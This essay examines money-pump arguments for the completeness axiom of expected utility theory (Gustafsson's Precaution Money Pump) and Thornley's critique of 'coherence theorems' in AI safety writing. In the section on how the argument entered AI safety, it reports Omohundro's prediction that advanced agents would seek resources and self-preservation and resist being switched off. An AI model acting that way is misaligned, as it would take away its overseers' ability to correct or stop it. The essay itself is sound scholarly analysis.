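| Node | Offer | Where declining may lead | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | B− | A | either, because of the gap |
| 3 | B | B− or A | takes B, by precaution |
| 2 | A−− | B | either, because of the gap |
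| 1 | A− | A−− or B | takes A−, by precaution |

At node 4, A scores higher on the first function and B− scores higher on the second, so the agent has no preference between them, and neither choice would be irrational.

At node 3, the agent can take B or move on to a choice between A and B−. This choice has the same structure as the small tree, with B in the role of X. B− is a souring of B, and the agent doesn't prefer A to B−, so it must take B.

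At node 2, the agent therefore expects to get B if it declines. It has a preferential gap between A−− and B, so it might accept or decline.

At node 1, declining in effect leads to a choice between A−− and B. The precaution principle applies again, with A− as X. A−− is a souring of A−, and the agent doesn't prefer B to A−−. So the agent must take A−, which is one point worse on both functions than the A it already had.

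This is a forcing pump. The exploiter collects a payment at node 1 and never has to hand over B, which it might have had to do in the earlier schemes.

Agents with complete preferences avoid the pump. An agent that uses only the first function would decline every offer and keep A. One that uses only the second would decline twice and take B at node 3. A third agent might add the two scores, which makes A and B worth 10 each, A− and B− worth 8, and A−− worth 6. This agent is indifferent between A and B, but it would choose A over B− at node 4 and would never take A−− at node 2, so it ends up with A or B and loses nothing. The agent with a gap is vulnerable because its preferences don't rule out the soured option at node 2 or at node 4.

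The payment can be large. If small changes in money don't alter the agent's preferences, Gustafsson can extend the series backwards, so that the agent first chooses between paying a large sum and facing a long run of these pumps with gradually smaller payments.

### Self-trust after an irrational choice

The reasoning above starts from node 4, which a rational agent never reaches. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz designed the Upfront Money Pump to avoid this weakness by making every recommended choice end the series. The Precaution Money Pump lacks this feature because the agent might decline at node 2 and go on to node 3.

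Gustafsson therefore gives a second proof, which assumes no more self-trust than the Upfront Money Pump does. It rules out the later nodes one at a time:

1. Suppose a rational agent could reach node 4. It might choose either A or B− there, so by precaution it would be irrational to decline at node 3. But the agent can only reach node 4 by declining at node 3. So a rational agent cannot reach node 4.
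2. Suppose it could reach node 3. By the first step, declining there would be irrational, so it would take B. At node 2 it might then take A−− or go on to B, and by precaution it would be irrational to decline at node 1. But the agent can only reach node 3 by declining at node 1. So a rational agent cannot reach node 3.
3. Suppose it could reach node 2. By the second step, declining there would be irrational, so it would take A−−. At node 1 it would then be choosing between A− and A−−, and it prefers A−. So it would be irrational to decline at node 1, and a rational agent cannot reach node 2.

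A rational agent therefore accepts the first offer.

The third step has the agent take A−− at node 2 despite its gap between A−− and B, which may look suspicious. Gustafsson needs this claim only under the supposition that a rational agent could get to node 2, which the proof then refutes. The result would be the same if the agent might take either option at node 2, because declining at node 1 could then leave it with A−− or B, and precaution would again require it to take A−.

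### From the payment to the axiom

At node 1, the agent can't avoid irrationality. If it declines, it violates Minimal Unidimensional Precaution. If it accepts, it knowingly pays for what it could have kept for free, which violates Gustafsson's Principle of Unexploitability.

So far this shows only that the preferences lead to trouble in one tree. To establish completeness, Gustafsson also needs the premise from the background section that preferences which force an agent into irrationality in one possible situation are irrational in all of them. He calls this the Principle of Preferential Invulnerability and defends it by denying that there is rational luck. Philosophers disagree about moral luck, or whether how good or bad we are can depend on circumstances outside our control. Gustafsson thinks that an agent's rationality, at least, should not depend on which situation it happens to be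 in.

The complete argument has ten premises.

| Premise | Its part in the argument |
|---|---|
| Weak Insensitivity to Souring | A gap survives some souring of at least one of the two prospects |
| Symmetry of Souring Sensitivity | If it survives a souring on one side, it also survives one on the other |
| Backward induction at nodes the agent can reach without an irrational choice | The agent predicts its choices at later nodes and acts on the prediction |
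| Decision-Tree Separability | Taking A−− at node 2 or B− at node 4 is not irrational |
| Irrationality of Single Sourings | Step 2 in the derivation of precaution |
| Rational Decomposition | Step 3 in the derivation |
| Future-Choice Independence | Steps 1 and 6 in the derivation |
| Possibility of the Precaution Money Pump | An agent could face this series of offers with these outcomes |
| Principle of Unexploitability | Accepting A− at node 1 is irrational |
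| Principle of Preferential Invulnerability | The verdict on this tree extends to every situation |

The two premises about souring provide the prospects used in the pump. Gustafsson treats the first as a stipulation about what counts as a gap, as the background section explained. The second is a substantive assumption, which he needs because the pump uses soured versions of both A and B. He argues that a gap involves some perplexity about how the two prospects compare, and that if this perplexity can persist when one prospect is made slightly worse, it should also be able to persist when the other is.

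With two utility functions, symmetry follows as long as sourings can be small enough. If A is ahead of B on one function and behind on the other, a slight reduction in either prospect changes neither fact. Symmetry may fail if the agent cares only about things that come in indivisible units, because even the smallest souring may then eliminate one prospect's lead. Gustafsson suggests using a lottery that imposes the loss only with some probability, in which case the exploiter gains only with some probability but still risks nothing. Symmetry may also fail when the agent compares existing with never existing, since there may be no slightly worse version of never existing. Gustafsson excludes this case by restricting the theory to outcomes that could figure in a decision the agent might face.

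Unexploitability is the basic assumption of money-pump arguments in general, and all of Gustafsson's also assume Preferential Invulnerability, so someone who rejects either has no reason to single out the argument for completeness. An objection specific to that argument would have to target the precaution principle or Decision-Tree Separability. The Irrationality of Single Sourings, Rational Decomposition and Future-Choice Independence serve only to derive the precaution principle, so a reader who finds that principle compelling on its own could drop all three.

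Gustafsson cannot drop separability in this way, because he uses it twice. It is a premise in the derivation of precaution, and it also ensures that the agent in the pump might choose the soured options. Suppose an agent could rationally exclude B− at node 4 because it had already turned down B, and exclude A−− at node 2 because it had turned down A−. Declining at node 1 could then lead only to A or B, and the agent would have no reason to pay. When Thornley defended a policy of this kind in 2023, Gustafsson replied that his pump relies on separability and that his separate defence of separability rules out the policy.

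### Certainty about the later choice

Precaution looks pointless for an agent that already knows how it will choose. Suppose that whenever the agent has no preference between two options, it takes the one that scores higher on the second function. In the small tree, it is then certain that it would choose B over A− at node 2, because B scores 10 and A− scores −1. Giving up A at node 1 therefore leads to B as surely as a direct swap, which would be rational. Minimal Unidimensional Precaution still forbids giving up A at node 1.

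Gustafsson considers this objection in *Money-Pump Arguments* and answers that his derivation assumes nothing about what the agent expects to choose. If the four premises are true, they also hold for an agent that is certain it will take B. He suspects that the objection seems strong because people confuse it with a different one. They may be thinking that an agent with a tie-breaking rule would be irrational to violate the rule at node 2. That would block the derivation at step 4, but it contradicts Decision-Tree Separability because it makes the status of the choice depend on something other than the remaining options.

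This answer is logically sound. But if the premises imply that an agent must take precautions against something it is certain not to do, the critic may have a reason to doubt one of them.

Rabinowicz proposed a counterexample to Rational Decomposition that gives some support to this doubt. He represents incomplete preferences by a set of complete rankings among which the agent is undecided. In this case there are two rankings. The first puts B above A and A above A−, and the second puts A above A− and A− above B. Swapping A for B is acceptable on the first ranking, and swapping B for A− is acceptable on the second. But making both swaps is unacceptable on either ranking, because both put A above A−. So making both swaps seems irrational, although neither swap is irrational on its own.

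Gustafsson objects that the agent in this example judges the first swap without looking ahead. Rabinowicz then suggests amending the example so that the agent does look ahead but is wrongly confident that it will choose B at node 2. This is the same as the agent with the tie-breaking rule when it breaks that rule. Gustafsson falls back on his argument about guidance, that prohibiting only the series as a whole would never steer the agent away from completing it.

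A critic can accept this point about guidance and use it against the Irrationality of Single Sourings. The agent's first choice was sensible given what it reasonably expected, and its preferences allowed the second. If neither choice was wrong, perhaps the pair was not irrational either, and the agent merely failed to predict its second choice. Gustafsson's principle still applies to this agent, because it covers anyone who knows the tree and makes both choices, even if they never intended to end up with A−. Whether that is too strict depends on how much it matters, by itself, that the agent ended up with A− when it could have had A.

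### Choosing well later

Another objection does not need a tie-breaking rule. An agent facing the Precaution Money Pump can keep A by declining every offer, or decline twice and take B. Neither course goes against its preferences. It will end up with A−− or B− only if it chooses them. Because it controls those choices, it could avoid making later mistakes without paying to prevent them.

It is hard to explain why choosing B− later would be a mistake. At node 4 the agent chooses between A and B−, and its preferences don't favour A. The only objection to B− is that the agent could have had B earlier. If that fact gives the agent a reason to choose A, then Decision-Tree Separability is false. Otherwise, the agent might well choose B−, and it would "choose well" only by chance.

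But a chance of choosing badly may not justify the payment either. Suppose the agent expects to toss a coin at node 4. Declining at node 3 then has expected scores of (4.5, 4.5), compared with (0, 10) for B. Declining scores higher on the first function and lower on the second, so the agent has no preference for taking B. It would prefer B only if it thought its probability of choosing B− at node 4 was at least 10/11, or about 91%.

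There is also a gap at node 1 if the agent expects to take B at node 3 and to toss a coin at node 2. Declining at node 1 then has expected scores of (4, 4), compared with (9, −1) for A−. The agent would prefer to pay only if it thought the chance of choosing A−− was at least 11/12, or about 92%.

These figures undermine the quick argument for precaution, on which moving on has a possible downside and no upside. The argument works if the agent is indifferent between A and B. A is then exactly as good as B, so for an agent that satisfies independence, any gamble between A and B− is worse than B, however unlikely B− is. But if there is a gap between A and B, moving on does have a possible upside, because A is 10 points better than B on one of the two functions, even though the agent does not prefer it.

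Gustafsson's derivation of Minimal Unidimensional Precaution does not use probabilities, so the calculation does not refute it. But the calculation does show that an agent that compares expected scores on both functions has no preference for paying at node 1. The agent's obligation to pay comes entirely from the four premises, so someone who finds that obligation strange can treat it as evidence against them.

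### Pairs that nobody has compared

No agent could ever consider every possible pair of prospects. Gustafsson replies to this objection with the pocket calculator example from the background section, since a calculator needs only a procedure, not a stored list. He adds that this fits von Neumann and Morgenstern's original idea that an agent can say which of two alternatives it prefers when presented with them.

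The reply also blocks an easy way to avoid the pump, which is to claim a gap between A and B and then settle on a preference once the offers begin. If the agent had never compared A and B, then on Gustafsson's account this doesn't show that it had a gap. If it had compared them and did have a gap, which it then had to give up to avoid paying, he takes that to show that the gap was irrational.

Another objection, which Gustafsson attributes to Peter Wakker, is that there are pairs no agent could ever choose between. In an example from John Broome, someone can stay at home, visit Rome or go mountaineering. Staying at home is cowardly when the only alternative is mountaineering, but not when the only alternative is Rome, so the person may care about which alternative was on offer. Completeness then seems to require a preference between mountaineering and staying at home with Rome as the only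 alternative. Nobody can face that choice, because mountaineering would then also be an alternative to staying at home.

Gustafsson's solution is to redescribe the outcomes. He treats two outcomes as the same whenever rationality requires indifference between them, and as different otherwise. Here the person may reasonably care about cowardice rather than the list of alternatives. The outcome to compare is therefore staying at home without being a coward, which could be on offer together with mountaineering. He needs a solution of this kind for the pump too, since Preferential Invulnerability applies only to possible situations. The drawback is that the argument now depends on a view about which differences between outcomes a rational agent may care about, and not only on the structure of the agent's preferences.

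### What the other axioms need from completeness

Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms all assume completeness, as the previous section noted, but they lean on it in different ways.

Completeness rules out one kind of transitivity violation, in which A ≽ B and B ≽ C but there is a preferential gap between A and C. The other violations are strict cycles, which the Upfront Money Pump covers, and patterns that include indifference, such as A ≻ B ≻ C ∼ A. Gustafsson has two ways of turning the patterns with indifference into strict cycles, one using lotteries and the other using sourings. In the souring method, since the agent prefers A to B, there should be a slightly soured A− that it still prefers to B. Since it is indifferent between C and A, it should prefer C to A−. This gives the cycle B ≻ C ≻ A− ≻ B.

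The second method works only if a souring always breaks indifference. Someone might say they are indifferent between a free trip to Austin and a free trip to Boston, and still indifferent if the Boston trip costs a dollar. Gustafsson answers that this kind of indifference behaves just like a preferential gap, so a version of the Precaution Money Pump will exploit it. His defence of this argument for transitivity therefore relies on the pump for completeness a second time.

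An agent that prefers A to B can violate independence in three ways when we mix the same chance of C into both. It might prefer the lottery with B, be indifferent between the two lotteries, or have a preferential gap between them.

If the agent prefers the lottery between B and C to the lottery between A and C, there is a pump that does not need completeness. The agent holds the lottery between B and C, and can pay a small amount at the start to keep it with no further offers. If it refuses and the lottery yields B, the exploiter will offer it A in exchange, and it will accept. The agent foresees that refusing would in effect give it the lottery between A and C, so it pays. Gustafsson uses transitivity to reduce the case of indifference to this one. He has no separate pump for a gap between the two lotteries, and relies on completeness to exclude it.

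Gustafsson's argument for continuity assumes the other three axioms, but he still describes it as only almost a money-pump argument because the exploiter has to accept an arbitrarily small chance of giving something up.

Thornley concluded in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that completeness matters for two reasons to anyone who hopes to defend expected utility theory with money pumps. An agent with a gap in its preferences is not an expected utility maximiser. And if that gap is rational, Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity do not establish that the agent must satisfy those axioms.

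That is true of the axioms as the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem states them, but Gustafsson's arguments for some weaker requirements don't assume completeness. These include his pumps against strict cycles, his arguments for Suzumura consistency (the weakened form of transitivity from the background section), and his pump against an agent that prefers A to B but prefers the lottery with B to the lottery with A. An agent with gaps in its preferences can therefore still be exploited for other reasons. The agent with two utility functions has none of these other defects, and the pump for completeness is the only one of Gustafsson's that could force it to pay.

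## The 2023 claim that there are no coherence theorems

For about fifteen years before Gustafsson published his pump for completeness in 2022, people writing about the risks of advanced AI had treated a similar conclusion as settled mathematics. They held that an agent that does not maximise expected utility is liable to give up things it values for nothing, and they called the results behind this claim "coherence theorems". In February 2023 Thornley reviewed the theorems they cited and concluded, in *There are no coherence theorems*, that none supports the claim.

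### How the argument entered AI safety

Thornley traces the claim to *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, a 2007 paper that the computer scientist Steve Omohundro also presented as a talk. Omohundro wanted to predict how a program that rewrites itself would behave, even though someone who understands the current version may not understand the next one. He turned to the economic theory of rational choice, which von Neumann and his successors had based on axioms. Because an AI with a complicated history need not obey those axioms, he thought it would be more convincing to show that disobeying them would leave the AI worse off.

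He therefore replaced the axioms with what he called vulnerabilities, anything that uses up an agent's resources without any benefit from the agent's own point of view. His main example is someone who would rather be in San Francisco than Palo Alto, in Berkeley than San Francisco, and in Palo Alto than Berkeley. This person wastes time and fuel driving in a loop. Animals can have similar vulnerabilities, because evolution only removes the ones that matter in situations that actually occur. For example, a bird spent a month attacking its own reflection in his car's bumper. A self-improving system would look for its vulnerabilities in advance and remove them.

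Omohundro considered choices with known outcomes, known probabilities (as in roulette) or partial information (as in horse races). He stated as a theorem that an agent with no vulnerabilities in any of these cases must behave as a "rational economic agent", with a utility function and subjective probabilities. He then argued that almost any such agent would seek efficiency, self-preservation, resources and new ways to reach its goals. In his view, even a chess program would resist being switched off, because it couldn't win any more games.

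Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, developed the argument in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). He began by asking why an AI would care that expected utility is popular among academics. He answered that a family of theorems leads to expected utility from different starting points. He argued that an agent that avoids defeating its own purposes in some sense must be consistent in a corresponding sense. He claimed that a consistent ordering of cities keeps an agent from paying to go in circles, but not that logic can tell it which city to prefer. He called his demonstrations informal and referred readers who wanted the real mathematics to results such as Cox's theorem and the Complete Class Theorem.

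Thornley sets out the argument in two premises and a conclusion:

1. There are coherence theorems, which state that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently advanced artificial agents will be representable as maximising expected utility.

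Writers then usually add that such agents will probably seek power and resist attempts to shut them down or change their goals.

Earlier critics had mostly attacked other parts of this reasoning. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo agreed with his colleague Rohin Shah that any behaviour maximises some utility function if the function can cover entire histories of the world. Someone who pays $50 for each leg of a trip from San Francisco to San Jose to Berkeley and back may value the round trip itself. But Ngo did not dispute the theorems. *AI prediction case study 5* doubted that an AI would be driven to become an expected utility maximiser, but credited the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem with proving that anything else is exploitable. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), Grace defended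 the argument against Shah, and she too wrote that an agent which doesn't maximise expected utility will, in at least some situations, make strictly worse choices by its own standards. In attacking the first premise, Thornley therefore challenged something that both sides had largely accepted.

### Representation theorems

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem involves no trades or losses, so showing that violating an axiom leads to a dominated strategy takes a separate argument.

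Leonard Savage's theorem has the same form. Von Neumann and Morgenstern assume that the probabilities are given, and one can interpret them as objective chances, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*. Savage instead derives the agent's degrees of belief, along with its utilities, from its preferences among acts whose results depend on unknown facts. But his axioms also require a complete and transitive ranking, and the theorem does not address what happens to an agent without one.

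The Bolker–Jeffrey theorem starts from preferences among propositions, such as "it rains tomorrow" or "I take the train", so it doesn't need Savage's sharp division between acts and states of the world. It too assumes a complete ranking and doesn't refer to dominated strategies.

### Theorems about belief

Dutch book arguments do involve guaranteed losses. Suppose an agent is 60% confident that it will rain and 60% confident that it won't. It regards 60 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, and also for a ticket that pays a dollar if it doesn't. If it buys both, it spends $1.20 and collects one dollar whatever the weather. A bookmaker can construct a set of bets like this if and only if the agent's degrees of belief violate the laws of probability. A related argument gives the same result for an agent that revises its beliefs by a rule other than conditionalisation,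 the standard way of updating probabilities on new evidence.

Both arguments constrain beliefs, not preferences. The bets pay in money, which the agent is assumed to rank without difficulty, so it never has to compare a Fabergé egg with a wedding album. The agent with two utility functions can assign a probability of exactly one half to a coin landing heads and still have a preference gap between A and B.

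Cox's theorem is further from what the argument requires, because it doesn't involve preferences or losses. It starts from conditions on degrees of belief, such as that confidence in a claim determines confidence in its negation, and proves that beliefs meeting these conditions have the same structure as probabilities.

### The Complete Class Theorem

The best candidate is the Complete Class Theorem, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald and uses dominance to derive an agent's probabilities instead of assuming them. A policy is a rule for choosing an action after each possible observation. It is dominated if another available policy does better in some possible circumstances and worse in none. According to the theorem, a policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities above zero to every circumstance.

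Suppose an agent hears a weather forecast that is right 80% of the time, then decides whether to take an umbrella. Taking the umbrella is worth 10 in the rain and 5 on a dry day. Going without is worth 0 in the rain and 10 on a dry day.

| Policy | Average utility if it rains | Average utility if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the umbrella | 10 | 5 |
| Follow the forecast | 8 | 9 |
| Never take the umbrella | 0 | 10 |
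| Do the opposite of the forecast | 2 | 6 |

Following the forecast beats doing the opposite in both kinds of weather, so doing the opposite is dominated and is not the best choice for any probability of rain. None of the other three policies is dominated, and each is best for some probability of rain: never taking the umbrella if it is at most 1/9, following the forecast if it is between 1/9 and 2/3, and always taking the umbrella if it is at least 2/3.

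The proof finds these probabilities geometrically. We can plot each policy as a point, with its utility in the rain on one axis and its utility on a dry day on the other. The utilities for following the forecast add up to 17, and we can draw a straight line through all the points with that total. The other three policies total 15, 10 and 8, so they and any random mixture of them lie below the line. A policy that dominated following the forecast would lie above the line. Adding the two utilities gives them equal weight, which corresponds to a 50% probability of rain. With more than two possible circumstances, the line becomes a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent.

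So the theorem supplies the probability of rain, but the table already included the utilities. The proof doesn't show that an agent must have such utilities. As Thornley points out, the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

An agent with preferential gaps has no such utilities, since real-valued utilities would rank every pair of options. In his exchange with Yudkowsky, Thornley pointed out that without a real-valued utility function, we can't write a policy as a list of numbers or plot it as a point. We then can't draw the line that the proof uses to derive probabilities.

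The theorem does not settle whether an agent with gaps in its preferences avoids dominated strategies, so anyone who wants to use it to support the first premise must show that advanced agents have complete preferences.

### Two errors in Omohundro's derivation

Omohundro claimed to derive expected utility theory from the absence of vulnerabilities, without any of the usual axioms. Thornley finds two errors in the derivation.

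The first is that Omohundro ignores completeness. This leads him to confuse acyclicity, which rules out only circles of strict preference, with transitivity. Suppose a driver prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto and Berkeley to San Francisco, but has a preferential gap between Berkeley and Palo Alto. These preferences violate transitivity but contain no cycle. The driver might go from Palo Alto to San Francisco to Berkeley, but doesn't prefer Palo Alto to Berkeley, so need not go around again.

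Omohundro also assumes that any transitive relation puts everything in a single order. A different driver might prefer both San Francisco and Berkeley to Palo Alto but have a gap between the two, so that San Francisco isn't ranked above, below or level with Berkeley. Those preferences are still transitive, so an argument that only rules out driving in circles can't produce a utility function for either driver.

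The second error is to ignore continuity. An agent might refuse any amount of money for even the smallest increase in its chance of death, and care about money only when the chances of death are equal. It can rank every pair of prospects without cycles, but no ordinary utility function represents its preferences, because under such a function a large enough sum would outweigh a tiny enough risk. Omohundro described his argument for choices with known probabilities as a simpler variant of one that the economist Jerry Green published in 1987. Thornley replies that Green assumed every von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom except independence, and claimed to offer "only a qualified bolstering" of the argument for independence.

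The confusion about completeness is enough by itself to defeat the derivation.

### Whether the title is wrong

Many of the first replies to *There are no coherence theorems* objected to its title. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, called it "straightforwardly wrong" because the cited theorems are real and concern a kind of coherence. He argued that the same reasoning would let someone claim there are no voting impossibility theorems, because Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting rests on assumptions that nobody has proved to hold universally. Jaime Sevilla, the director of the research group Epoch AI, asked how the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem could not be a coherence theorem.

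Both dispute the use of a word. Thornley answered that he was using the term as earlier writers had, and quoted eight passages to show this. He added that people may call the theorems whatever they like, because the first premise is false whatever the theorems are called. Another commenter, David Johnston, suggested that a title like "You don't need to maximise utility to avoid domination" would have caused less trouble.

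Rohin Shah's reply began as an objection to Thornley's distinction between theorems and arguments. Thornley had written that a theorem needs no substantive assumptions, and Shah pointed out that theorems usually have the form "suppose X, then Y". He stated a theorem to show that avoiding money pumps can yield one. It concerns an agent with a definite price for moving from any possible world to any other, where a negative price means that the agent demands payment. If the agent would pay $2 to move from world 1 to world 2 and $3 to move from world 2 to world 3, it must demand at least $5 to return from world 3 to world 1. Otherwise, someone could profit by trading with it through all three moves.

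Thornley accepted that this is a theorem, but said that it establishes only acyclicity. Shah himself noted that it assumes completeness, because the agent has a price for every move. Even an agent with all these prices may have no utility function. For example, it could demand $3 to swap the egg for the album and $3 to swap back. Nobody can profit by taking that agent through a cycle of swaps, but prices that reflected the difference in utility between the two objects would have opposite signs.

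Shah then proposed a different statement: if an agent has complete, transitive preferences and does not pursue dominated strategies, it must be representable as maximising expected utility. By the end of the exchange, they agreed about the mathematics. Thornley accepted that Shah's statement describes a theorem, and Shah accepted that there are no coherence theorems in Thornley's sense, though he found the definition odd.

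They still disagreed about whether anyone had made a serious mistake. Shah argued that an English summary of a theorem can't list every condition, and that he had already made the substantive criticism in an earlier post, which has a section headed "There are no coherence arguments that say you must have preferences". His first point doesn't justify omitting completeness, which has been controversial since the 1940s and which the prediction about AI depends on. It also doesn't explain why writers cited Cox's theorem, which has nothing to do with preferences.

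John Wentworth's later *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024) has the same limitation. It considers an agent in a world where the current state and the agent's action fully determine the next state, and where value attaches to the state at some final time. One reader who considered Wentworth's theorems the best available noted that they assume complete preferences, at least as far as behaviour goes.

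### Whether completeness is a fair assumption

Habryka also objected on substance. He thought completeness was quite reasonable and challenged Thornley to describe a realistic case in which a highly intelligent, powerful and economically useful system has incomplete preferences. Thornley replied that he was working on it.

Other commenters gave reasons to expect gaps in an agent's preferences. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit called completeness "actually crazy", because real agents use resources to process every bit of information. Habryka agreed that no real agent is complete in that sense, but said that none is perfectly Bayesian either. Johnston suggested that closing some gaps properly might require a hundred times as much thinking, while closing them arbitrarily might make the agent's preferences intransitive, exposing it to the money pumps it was trying to avoid.

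These points about the effort of comparing prospects are weaker than they look. Gustafsson treats a preference as a disposition to rank two prospects on comparing them, so a comparison that takes a lot of effort does not by itself leave a gap in the agent's preferences. But if it takes so much effort that the agent could never finish it, the agent has no such disposition, and the points hold.

The forecaster Nuño Sempere offered two cases that don't depend on cost. An AI might learn to imitate human values, including their gaps. Or its developers might train it to do nothing whenever a situation is unlike its training, so that it always keeps the default option when someone offers it a trade. Such a system would keep A if A were the default and B if B were the default, and a small bonus wouldn't change either choice. That looks like a preferential gap, although one could also say that the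 system strictly prefers to leave things as they are.

None of this shows that advanced AI will have incomplete preferences. But Habryka also concedes something to Thornley with this challenge, since a theorem that assumes completeness can't be evidence for it. Anyone who finds the assumption reasonable needs to defend it with facts about how AI systems arise or behave.

### Yudkowsky's attempt to complete the theorem

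Yudkowsky replied that Thornley had failed to distinguish representation theorems from coherence theorems, and offered to supply the arguments for transitivity and completeness that the Complete Class Theorem lacks. For transitivity, he would charge an agent with cyclic preferences a penny for each trade around the cycle. For completeness, he would take two goods that the agent can't compare and swap one for the other in whichever direction helped to complete a money pump. He didn't expect the agent to object, since it has no preference either way. With both axioms in place, the Complete Class Theorem applies, and the result is a coherence theorem.

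This reply is the most direct attack on Thornley's position, because if both pumps worked, the first premise would be true and it wouldn't matter what it was called.

The pump for transitivity has the same flaw as Omohundro's derivation, since it rules out only cyclic preferences. Another commenter tried to extend it to an agent that prefers A to B and B to C but is indifferent between A and C. This agent starts with C, pays a dollar to get B and another to get A, and then trades A for C plus one dollar. It ends up with C again, a dollar poorer. Thornley conceded that this rules out one kind of intransitivity. But if the agent has a gap between A and C, adding a dollar to C may not make the agent prefer it to A, so the agent can keep A.

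The money pump for completeness is Chang's non-forcing scheme, which succeeds if the agent accepts every swap between incomparable options. But the agent is free to refuse, and one commenter observed that someone who finds two things incomparable may well object to a swap that an indifferent person would accept.

Yudkowsky's pump can still work under a weaker assumption, however. Suppose the agent tosses a coin whenever its preferences don't settle a choice, and the exploiter may repeat an offer. If the exploiter offers B for A up to ten times, the agent will almost certainly accept at some point. If the exploiter then offers A− for B up to three times, the agent has a 7/8 chance of accepting. Overall, the agent ends up with A− about 87% of the time.

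This agent can be exploited even if it looks ahead. If it gives up A, it has a 7/8 chance of ending up with A− and a 1/8 chance of ending up with B, with expected scores of about (7.9, 0.4). A scores (10, 0), which is better on the first function and worse on the second, so the agent still has a gap and still tosses its coin. An exploiter who stops at three offers of A− will usually succeed. A fourth offer would raise the chance of ending up with A− to 15/16 and push the expected score on the second function below zero, so an agent that foresaw it would strictly prefer to keep A.

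So the pump works quite well even on an agent that chooses at random rather than accepting every swap, and an agent with gaps in its preferences needs some rule for choosing within them to be safe. Thornley replied to Yudkowsky that an agent can follow such a rule by remembering the options it has turned down and never choosing anything worse than one of them. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't exclude such an agent, so it doesn't establish completeness, and the Complete Class Theorem still doesn't apply.

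Yudkowsky objected that Thornley's case was like pointing at a rock, which nobody can exploit because it has no preferences. He asked for an example of something powerful enough to steer the future that is neither Bayesian nor dominated. Thornley replied that a rock is a poor comparison because it can be represented as indifferent between everything, and therefore as complete. His own example was an agent, as powerful as one likes, that prefers A to A− and has gaps between each of them and B. Yudkowsky asked what this agent would do in particular situations and said that he cared about domination, not representability.

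That demand is reasonable because an agent can also do badly by passing up gains. But gaps in its preferences don't force an agent to pass up obvious gains. Another commenter pointed out that someone who can't rank an apple against a banana can still trade the apple for a banana and $10,000.

Another commenter objected that Thornley had only replaced completeness with several other assumptions, and Thornley agreed. On this view, avoiding dominated strategies without completeness requires an agent to know the trades in advance, use backward induction and adhere to a particular policy.

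## Remembering refused options as a way out of the pump

Under Thornley's policy, an agent that has turned down some option X never later chooses anything it strictly disprefers to X. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley claims that this policy protects an agent against every possible money pump for completeness and never requires the agent to change its preferences or act against them.

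Chang's scheme, in which the agent can swap A for B and then B for A−, is the easiest case. An agent that accepts B has turned down A. It prefers A to A−, so it refuses the second swap and ends with B. It loses nothing by refusing, because it doesn't prefer A− to B. The policy also protects an agent that tosses a coin whenever it has no preference. In the previous section, such an agent ended up with A− about 87% of the time, because the exploiter could repeat each offer several times. If it tossed the coin only between options the policy allows, it would always end up with A or B, however often the exploiter repeated the offers.

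### Why the policy never conflicts with a preference

Thornley assumes that the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows in advance what trades it will face, and can use backward induction. His proof concerns a decision tree with two nodes. At node 1 the agent can take X or go on to node 2, where it chooses between Y and Z.

1. Suppose the agent goes on to node 2. It knew the tree and could predict its later choice, so it must like at least one of Y and Z no less than X. Otherwise going on was certain to leave it with something worse than X, and it would have taken X.
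2. Suppose the policy now forces it to choose against a strict preference. The policy must then rule out one option, say Y, because the agent prefers X to Y, even though the agent prefers Y to Z.
3. Since X ≻ Y and Y ≻ Z, transitivity gives X ≻ Z.
4. Both Y and Z are then worse than X, which contradicts step 1.

The proof fails for cyclic preferences. The agent in the Upfront Money Pump prefers A to A−, A− to B, B to C, and C to A. If it declines A− and then B, it reaches a final choice between C and A. The policy rules out C, because the agent has turned down B and prefers B to C. The agent must therefore choose A, even though it prefers C. One commenter on Thornley's post objected that any agent, even one with cyclic preferences, can avoid money pumps by refusing whatever trade would complete one. That is true, but the cyclic agent has to choose against a strict preference to do so, while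 an agent with gaps and transitive preferences does not have to.

Foresight matters because without it the policy can leave an agent with no permitted option. Suppose the agent passes up A because it expects to choose between A+ and A− later, but then finds only A− and A−−. Both are worse than A, so the policy rules out both. Thornley, who gives this example, blames the agent's mistaken belief rather than its preferences. An agent with complete preferences would have made the same mistake.

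Chance can cause similar trouble even when the agent knows the tree. Suppose an agent turns down $5 for a coin toss that pays $20 or nothing, and the toss pays nothing. Someone then offers it $4. As originally worded, the policy forbids both taking the $4 and keeping nothing, since each is worse than the $5 the agent turned down. After a commenter raised such a case, Thornley restricted the policy to cases where no uncertainty has been resolved since the refusal. The agent can now take the $4. It has less than it could have had, but only because it lost a bet it had good reason to make.

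### Options that only later choices can reach

When an agent refuses a direct offer, it is clear what the agent has turned down. This is less clear in Hammond's tree, where the first choice is between two further choices. If the agent goes up, it chooses between A− and B, and if it goes down, it chooses between B− and A. An agent that goes up has not directly refused A, because nobody had yet offered it A. But if the policy covered only direct refusals, the agent could take A− when it could have had A by going down twice.

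The policy must therefore count an option as turned down as soon as the agent makes a choice that makes it unavailable. If the agent goes up in Hammond's tree, it has turned down A and B−, so it must take B rather than A−. If it goes down, it has turned down B and A−, so it must take A rather than B−.

Whether the agent would actually have chosen the lost option makes no difference. Suppose the agent could have reached X only at a node where it would have taken some W that it preferred to X. By transitivity, anything worse than X is also worse than W, so the policy would rule it out anyway.

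The wider reading also has to apply to a choice that ends the series. Thornley discusses a simpler rule from John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?*, under which an agent trades only for something it strictly prefers to what it has. This rule protects the agent from Chang's scheme, but it fails if the second offer is A+ instead of A−. The agent would have to accept B to get A+, but it doesn't prefer B to A, so it keeps A and misses a free improvement. Thornley's wording mentions only earlier refusals, so it doesn't forbid keeping A either. If keeping A counts as turning down A+, the policy does forbid it.

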